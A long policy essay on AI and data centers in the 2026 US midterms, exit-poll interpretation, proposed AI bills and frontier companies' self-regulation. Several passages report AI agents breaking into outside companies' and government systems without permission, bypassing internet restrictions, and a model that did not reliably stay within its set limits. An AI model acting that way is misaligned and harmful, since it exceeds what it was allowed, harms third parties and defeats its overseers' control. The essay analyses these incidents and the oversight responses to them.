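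The Texas governor's race was about data center permits. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", then halted new permits in August 2026. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only". The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was indeed still issuing some permits through an automatic system, which Texas then shut down. Hinojosa promised a data center moratorium and won. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, had also turned against data centers as the backlash grew, and lost the Senate race to the Democrat James Talarico.

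In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms ran partly on a moratorium on data center construction and won the governorship, which Republicans had held for more than two decades. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites Reuters for her win and relays an estimate that Texas will have about a quarter of the data center capacity to be added in the US by 2030. If Hinojosa gets her moratorium, it will therefore matter far more to AI companies than most local bans. She could probably extend a pause on state permits herself, but a general construction ban would probably require a law.

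Ohio also elected a Democratic governor who takes a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado's 8th congressional district was more directly about AI. Miller and colleagues report that he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. But the law he was best known for, the Colorado AI Act, dealt with discrimination in hiring, housing and similar decisions. So a voter could choose Rutinel because of his record on AI without having a view on how OpenAI or Anthropic should test a model.

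Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, was the clearest example of a winning candidate with a frontier safety platform. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but tied it to jobs and affordability. He also attacked his opponent, Mike Rogers, over Elon Musk's political spending, some of which had helped Rogers.

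| Race | Democratic winner | Main messages on AI or technology | Mostly about frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown | Data centers | No |
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa | A moratorium on building data centers | No |
| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | A moratorium on building data centers | No |
| Colorado's 8th district | Manny Rutinel | His record on state AI laws | No |
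| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews | Children's safety online, phone-free schools | No |
| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | A new agency, a superintelligence ban, jobs and living costs | Partly |

These races are not a random sample, and the candidates also said other things about AI. But the pattern makes sense as a way to win votes. Voters already had complaints about data centers, and the incumbent may have voted for the tax breaks. A candidate who wants outside testing of AI models has to explain what the testing is for before she can blame anyone for the lack of it.

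Billionaires were also an easier target. Miller and colleagues put Musk's spending for Republicans in Texas at roughly $224 million, and Democrats won almost all the statewide races there. Voters can resent such spending without caring what Musk's company xAI does with its models.

### One survey behind all the headlines

After the vote, NBC, CBS and the Associated Press (AP) each published findings on how much AI had mattered. All three used the same poll, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

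The research firm SSRS ran the survey, called the Voter Poll, for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox, MS Now and NBC. SSRS (2026) describes 2026 as the first general election in a decade in which the networks and AP worked together in this way. AP and Fox previously used a separate survey, so readers could compare two sets of results. In 2026, a flaw in the Voter Poll would have affected all seven organizations' figures.

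The term "exit poll" is also misleading, since most respondents were not interviewed outside a polling place. According to AP, SSRS planned to survey about 75,000 voters in all 50 states before the polls closed, mostly from October 22 onward. It recruited them by mail, phone and text and from two online panels. Some members of one panel joined through internet advertising and are not a random sample, so SSRS checked that they were registered and adjusted the results. On Election Day, interviewers were due to add about 25,000 voters at polling places in 15 states, including Ohio, Texas and Georgia.

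*How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) gives a sample of about 79,500 and a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. AP's later figure of roughly 100,000 presumably includes the polling-place interviews. With a sample this large, chance has little effect on the results, and the wording of the questions matters much more.

Twenty-three percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major factor. Coverage focused mainly on the combined figure of 56%.

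The question combined AI and data centers, and news reports described it differently. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that 23% had called data centers crucial. An AP story in the Los Angeles Times, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies, poll shows*, said that about a quarter had called AI crucial. CBS referred to "AI data centers". A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about losing control of AI could both have answered "crucial", so the result doesn't show how many people had each concern.

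Two other questions in the poll were clearer, though neither was about rules for AI companies. About 6 in 10 voters said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and 76% would oppose a new data center in their community.

AI also looks less important next to the other issues in the same survey:

| Factor in the vote for Congress | Crucial | Crucial or major |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | More than half | Not reported |
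| Cost of living | About half | About 9 in 10 |
| Iran war | About a third | Not reported |
| AI and data centers | 23% | 56% |

A majority of voters in NBC's poll called AI and data centers an important factor, but the Cato Institute points out that AI came last in several of NBC's lists. Both sides can therefore quote the poll accurately.

According to Cato, the share who called AI and data centers crucial or major was 57% in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio was 1 point below the country as a whole, even though it had 21 local measures on data centers and a Senate race in which both parties fought over them. If the answers had mostly come from people living near proposed sites, Ohio's share should have been higher. The answers seem to reflect a general unease that was about as common in places with little local campaigning.

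### How many votes could AI have moved?

The 23% of voters who called AI and data centers crucial backed Democrats by 66% to 31%. This group therefore contributed about 8 points (23% of its 35-point gap) to the Democrats' 14-point national margin.

That would be AI's whole contribution if these voters would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, in which case Democrats would have won by 6 points without the issue. A fairer comparison assumes they would otherwise have voted like the remaining 77% of voters. Those voters supplied the other 6 points of the margin, so they backed Democrats by about 7.7 points. On that assumption, AI added 6.3 points.

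Both figures are far too high, because they count everyone who cared about AI and voted Democratic more often than average as having been persuaded by the issue. The table also shows the effect if the issue changed only a few of their votes. Each voter who switches from the Republican candidate to the Democrat moves the margin by two votes, because the Republican loses one and the Democrat gains one.

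| What "crucial" voters would have done without the issue | Points AI added to the national margin | Democrats' margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 8 | 6 |
| Voted like everyone else | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 20 would have voted Republican instead of Democratic | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 in 50 would have voted Republican instead of Democratic | 0.9 | 13.1 |

Democrats would have won the national vote comfortably in every row of the table. The table leaves out the 33% who called AI a major factor, though AI may have affected their votes too. If AI switched 1 in 100 of them to the Democrats, that would add about 0.7 points to the Democratic margin.

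The main reason to prefer the lower rows is that Democrats already cared more about AI. In Pew's October survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 34% of those who backed Republicans called AI very important to their vote. If those rates held among November voters, the group that called AI very important would favor Democrats by 68% to 32%. Excluding minor candidates, the exit poll's "crucial" voters split the same way. The match is partly luck, since the two questions differ. But an ordinary difference in how much each party's voters worry about AI can produce the whole 35-point gap, even if AI changed nobody's vote.

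Applying the same method to living costs shows how badly it overstates an issue's effect. About 9 in 10 voters called living costs a crucial or major factor, and about 6 in 10 of that group voted Democratic. If most of the others voted Republican, then by this method living costs added around 20 points to a margin of only 14. Corruption and the Iran war would add more. The method fails because most people name several issues, and many choose them to fit a vote they had already decided on.

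A survey with better controls found some sign that opposition to data centers affected how people planned to vote. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that, among Americans who opposed a data center in their community in August, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents of data centers were still more likely to favor Democrats even with controls for party, ideology and demographics.

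This could mean that data centers influenced how people voted, but political loyalties may also have shaped views on data centers. President Trump praised data centers and told Americans that if they wanted to live in "squalor", they should not have one. His praise may have turned people who already disliked him against data centers and made his admirers more tolerant of them. A single survey of 1,000 people can't separate these explanations. Interviewing the same people in the spring and again in the autumn would help, because researchers could see whether views on data centers or voting intentions changed first.

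An effect of 1 or 2 points is a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured it. An effect of that size would not have decided who controlled the House, but it could have decided a very close race. It would include votes cast over electricity bills, so the part due to frontier safety must be smaller.

### Was it "AI's first big election"?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), an article in Time, credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went further, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal.

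The national evidence is against Yao. According to the Los Angeles Times, about two-thirds of voters said Trump's own policies had driven up inflation, while about half of midterm voters in 2022 said the same of President Biden's. In Mesa's figures, 44% said they had cast their House vote to oppose Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". King (2026), in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, names the cost of living and the Iran war as the main causes.

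Rural voters are a useful test of the AI theory. CBS found that majorities in the rural areas of every state it listed opposed new data centers, and developers often want rural land. Yet rural voters nationally chose Republicans by 57% to 41%. Some may have switched parties over a data center, but most who opposed one evidently cared more about other things.

*It was a data center election after all* (2026), published by Reason, makes the best case that data centers were central to the midterms. Reason supports data centers, so it had no reason to exaggerate voters' hostility to them. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason concedes that this is a small minority, but argues that hardly anyone would have given that answer in 2024. It also argues that anger about data centers adds to anger about prices, because people blame data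 centers for higher electricity bills.

That second argument is plausible, so data centers could account for part of the effect of "inflation". But petrol, groceries and healthcare also make people angry about prices, and most households spend more on them than on electricity. Inflation had reached 3.7% by the election, and new data centers can't explain much of that.

But Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and that strategists from both parties told the New York Post just before the vote that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so attacking the centers no longer set a Democrat apart. This fits Texas, where Abbott and Paxton had both changed sides. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult seats may have been more willing to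 try a new subject, and would have done worse whatever they advertised. Comparing each candidate's result with the last election in the same seat would help to tell these explanations apart.

The campaign more clearly changed how politicians talk. Abbott went from courting AI companies to halting their permits in about a year, before anyone had voted. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" did not resonate where it needed to. This is only one lobbyist's impression, but the industry has relied heavily on competition with China as an argument against regulation, and she has little reason to criticize that argument.

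### What Democrats can do alone

From January 2027, Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a vote without Republican help. They can also prevent a vote in either chamber on a bill that overrides state AI laws. This may be the election's most certain effect on frontier companies, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are now safer from Congress than at any time since spring 2025.

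Subpoenas are the strongest tool Congress can use without passing a new law. When a social media user called for "televised trials" of technology executives on election night, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts replied, more as a joke than a plan, that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so a congressional committee may be the public's best chance of learning what OpenAI and Anthropic knew when their agents attacked other organizations.

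A subpoena comes close to level 2, but only for one set of documents. The company has to hand over what the committee asks for or fight the subpoena in court, but it has no duty to report the next incident. The committees will also have to divide their time between frontier companies and investigations into Trump's finances and the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to Congress in early December.

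Safety legislation may have to wait too. WFTV reports that the Democrats' plan for their first 100 days starts with reversing Medicaid cuts and restoring health insurance tax credits. Tom Suozzi, a moderate Democrat from New York, wanted House Democrats to spend 75% of their time on affordability and 25% on holding the administration to account. If other Democrats follow his formula, they will discuss AI mostly as a cause of high electricity bills.

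Democrats had not decided which committee should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined to rule out a select committee, a special panel that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer, who ran the closed-door AI forums of 2023, had not taken a position.

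A select committee could build up expertise and investigate a whole incident that would otherwise be split among several committees. But the House usually doesn't let select committees send bills to the floor, so the existing committees could block its recommendations. They would have less reason to help if they had opposed creating it.

Some members did not wait for their leaders. In November a bipartisan group launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus plans to help write bills and to quickly assess the causes of serious AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on companies choosing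 to talk. It could be more useful for finding Republicans willing to vote for a safety bill.

### Bills that also need Republicans

Members of both parties had proposed many AI bills by the end of November. Crowell & Moring describes the main ones, apart from the FRONTIER Act, as follows. The levels assume that each proposal becomes law as its sponsors describe it.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Level |
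|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | 4 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Rep. Ro Khanna | Ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for some company employees | 4 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu | Make companies able to shut down their systems, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | 4 |
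| Cantwell framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell | Require prompt reports of serious safety and security incidents | 2 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Allow lawsuits against developers and operators whose AI agents hack someone | None |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, but it could be very hard to apply. Its criteria for superintelligence include a system's ability to speed up AI research, to break into secure computer systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July. If a model has to meet only one criterion, the bill might ban models that companies already use. If it has to meet all of them, a company could argue for years that its model doesn't quite meet them. Either way, somebody would have to test models for these abilities, which is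 one argument for setting up the agency first.

Lieu's bill is narrower and easier to defend, because few people want a company to be unable to turn off its own system. Lieu will also have some influence as the Democratic caucus chair. But a shutdown order that follows a catastrophe comes too late for the first victims, and no company can switch off copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

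The lawsuit bill doesn't fit on the scale because it leaves companies free to act and makes them pay for the damage. It might still change their behavior more than the small fines in state laws, since a hacked business could claim its actual losses. It also has a Republican sponsor, Hawley, while most of the others in the table have none.

Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster on its own, but Trump could still veto a bill. With 259 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted. Cato expects the White House, which favors letting the industry regulate itself, to resist calls for broad regulation.

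Democrats could instead attach a safety rule to something Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defense bill. Supporters of preemption tried this method in 2025 and failed. Trump signed the energy bill on data center costs, but it also gave energy developers faster permits. To get him to sign an audit requirement for frontier companies, Democrats would need to offer something similar, and the obvious offer is preemption, which many of them have just spent two years blocking.

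State governments face fewer obstacles. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states and the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A governor whose party also controls the legislature doesn't face the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. But Democrats already had full control of California and New York when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act.

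## What the companies did under pressure in 2026

A company that expects a strict law may adopt milder rules itself before legislators act, hoping that demand for the law fades. Economists call this pre-emptive self-regulation, which differs from federal preemption, where Congress overrides state laws.

In 2026 AI companies paused training, shelved a model, called for slower progress and signed a pledge at the White House. Politics best explains the pledge, which was one of the steps that required the least sacrifice. The companies' larger sacrifices mostly followed accidents with their own models.

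### Why a company might regulate itself

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political campaigns take time and money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that winning it would cost 60. People would campaign for it and end up 40 ahead. But if companies voluntarily provide 41 of the benefit, the law would add only 59, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies then avoid the law by providing less than half of its benefit. The public still comes out slightly ahead, with 41 instead of 40, as long as the companies keep their word.

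The three economists tested the idea on factories' releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release less. The evidence is suggestive, but people who join conservation groups may also pressure factories as customers or employees. An AI company's caution also can't be measured by weight, as a factory's chemical releases can.

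Self-regulation can backfire. Lyon and Maxwell point out in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016) that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they can do more. Something like this has happened with AI. Frontier companies wrote safety plans voluntarily, and California, New York and the EU then made such plans compulsory.

The theory also implies that when a law becomes less likely, a company has less reason to keep a promise that costs it money.

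### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. The company promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

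The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a dangerous model in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model has catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would be hardest.

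Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The second was that no single company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, and the RAND research institute had called the highest level of security "currently not possible". The third was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

The theory would predict that last reason, because a company that expects no law gains little by acting as if one were coming. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws two months earlier, and Anthropic complained that safety had made little progress in Washington.

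But Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause when it might soon have had to act on it. Such a promise requires no sacrifice while the danger is years away. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) said it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the promise.

Competition had the same effect. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. According to the policy, if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This could well be true, but any company can use the same argument at any time to justify carrying on.

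Anthropic did add some duties. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report in certain circumstances, although none of its models required this in February. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, approve the choice of reviewers. The same month it clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it sees fit, which adds no restraint because any company is free to do that.

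No regulator had a role in any of this. Anthropic addresses its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the state probably could never have enforced the promise the company dropped.

The company was still willing to hold back a product. In the spring it gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. On June 2 it said it was adding another 150 organizations, and the same day Trump ordered a system for reviewing frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order (Fortune, 2026), which was easy to do because the reviews were voluntary.

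### The record from July to December

The table lists the main events that followed. The last column is a judgment about the main cause, and companies did not always give that reason.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could enforce it | Cost to the company | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that agents reached outside systems without permission | Unclear under California law | Damage to reputation | The incidents |
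| July 28 | Employees ask the government for ways to slow AI down | Nobody | None directly | Staff concern |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training | Only OpenAI | At least two weeks for part of its training | Its incident |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training and testing | Only Anthropic | Several weeks for part of its work | Its incidents |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Nobody | None unless Congress acts | Expected regulation |
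| September 12 | Anthropic promises to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Nobody | Some secrecy and staff time | Incidents and rivalry |
| By September 25 | OpenAI announces a broader pause | Only OpenAI | Possibly large | New incidents |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Only OpenAI | Sales of a new model | Poor results in its own tests |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Nobody directly | Auditors' fees and directors' time | Politics |
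| September 30 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The commission | Legal costs | Government action |
| December 3 | The Accord's signers agree on deadlines | Nobody directly | As for the Accord | Politics |

### Accidents and pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training.

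Axios later reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that for two weeks OpenAI had stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

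No law required either company to stop. Both acted within weeks of accidents involving their own agents, and Anthropic stopped the kind of test in which its agents had caused trouble. That is good reason to think the accidents prompted both decisions, but it doesn't rule out political pressure, because an accident also makes a law more likely. With the FRONTIER Act before Congress, OpenAI's managers could easily guess that a second accident would help it pass.

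OpenAI's second pause, in late September, covered training and much of the other work on its most capable models. News agencies disagree about what triggered it. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied it to incidents over the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) points to a new incident on September 20. If the Associated Press is right, fear of the authorities is a more plausible motive, because the government would have been one of the targets as well as a possible regulator.

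OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set for it. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI might have had to pay for any damage, so a cautious company would have made the same decision without political pressure. The decision counts as political restraint only if OpenAI would have released the model under less pressure, and nobody outside the company can know that.

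Companies that had no such accidents would make a useful comparison, because they face the same voters and Congress. If politics caused the pauses, those companies should have paused too. Meta may be one such company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That slightly weakens the case that accidents were the only cause. But Zuckerberg also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he doesn't seem to have been giving in to public demand.

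### What employees wanted

The July 28 statement "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures, called the statement the most important open letter in years, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Endorsing it required little of either company, since the letter asked the government to act.

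Axios described the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others, and one that keeps going while the rest slow down gets ahead. A law that binds them all would solve this, so a company can sincerely want a law and still refuse to slow down without one. But a company that never intends to slow down could make the same argument.

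Employees can pressure a frontier company more directly than voters can, because they can leave for a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he claims, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This account flatters Anthropic, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. But hiring could explain why one company copies another's safety measures even when no law is expected. Staff pressure may also have helped end Greg Brockman's super PAC donations.

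### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he did not propose halting training. His two reasons for slowing down were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that in six to twelve months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

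His plan has three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
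3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a level 1 pledge, but evaluators with daily access could find much more than an auditor who checks a company's paperwork once a year, as Illinois will require. The pledge also differs from what Anthropic gave up in February, because evaluators can report that a company is taking a risk, but the company decides whether to stop.

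Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state press called the slowdown a way to hold China back, and that Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Amodei was responding to politicians, they must have been in Congress or the states. He said that laws take time and that companies should act in the meantime.

Some critics read the essay as marketing for a share sale. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document that begins a US public offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI was also heading for a share sale, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). A warning that a product is frighteningly powerful can attract investors, but investors also pay for growth and may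 not like a chief executive who promises less of it. A planned share sale also can't explain why Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei, because Google has been a listed company for more than twenty years.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a simpler commercial motive for a coordinated slowdown, whatever they believed about the danger. They were ahead, and if every company slowed down by the same amount, they would keep their lead and spend less to defend it.

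Antitrust law may discourage AI companies from slowing down together. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need Congress to change the law first.

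In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. thezvi explains that Amodei meant his five main elements as a minimum and that he opposed broad preemption of state laws. This seems to fit better with a company that expects regulation and wants it to resemble the company's existing practices than with the economists' model, which predicts an attempt to prevent regulation. thezvi objects that Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate", and that by racing towards superintelligence the company leads others to do the same.

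### OpenAI asks for rules, and regulators ask questions

OpenAI changed its public position more than Anthropic did. In June its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, praised Trump's voluntary reviews. On September 9 the company called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Hugging Face attack and the FRONTIER Act came between these two statements.

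Politics is a good explanation for the statement, which was itself about politics. OpenAI had been supporting similar laws in several states in the hope of a single national standard, and by September a federal law looked more likely. Asking for rules gave OpenAI a better chance of influencing them. It also required nothing of OpenAI at the time, and the company could still oppose any particular bill.

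The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could apply pressure more directly. On September 30 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

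The FTC can make companies hand over documents, so its inquiry has more legal force than any of the companies' promises. But a few days later its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also became one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. His duty to help the industry succeed may make him less eager to punish its leading companies.

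OpenAI also appeared before an Australian parliamentary hearing. Such an appearance restrains a company only if the company has to reveal something it would otherwise have kept private.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and controls to keep them from hacking other systems;
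- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

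Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it and it has no penalties. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to the company's board, whereas Illinois will also require companies to share the audit results with the state and the public.

The text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law as the technology develops. The companies add that they are committed "regardless of whether this is required", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That statement could matter later because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that publicly promised an audit but never arranged one might be guilty of that. The other promises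 are so vague that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them.

The Accord fits the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation better than any other event in the table. The companies signed it five weeks before the midterms, while the FRONTIER Act was pending and large majorities were telling pollsters that AI companies weren't doing enough. Trump had opposed a slowdown and needed something else to offer worried voters, so he offered what he called "self-policing". The Accord took the idea of outside audits from the bills but left out the fines and shutdown orders.

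Voluntary commitments might not prevent regulation. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. Congress passed no AI safety law afterward, but it probably wouldn't have anyway, and several states passed their own. If the companies made the commitments to prevent regulation, they only partly succeeded.

The Accord added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier, when they agreed to let in evaluators. Meta is a better test because in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluation. A year later it signed the Accord, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step". Either Meta had changed its mind about outside scrutiny, or it had objected to the European version because regulators could use it.

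### Deadlines, but no audits yet

The Accord set no dates. On December 3, a month after the Democrats' victory, the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House's account of them:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring their models |
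| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are the best sign so far that the Accord will lead to anything, because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. The election may have encouraged the companies to agree to them, since Democrats could promise subpoenas. But the companies might have agreed to dates anyway, because any such agreement would eventually need a timetable and the administration had already told the Super Intelligence Force to deliver a report on AI's risks by early February.

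Under the Accord, outside auditors would start work a year before Illinois requires them. If a company hires a respected auditor, gives it full access and publishes its findings, the Accord will have achieved more than most state laws have. But a company could also meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a friendly consultant. The White House did not announce when an auditor must finish its work or whether the public will see it. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have one month before the board committees are due to meet.
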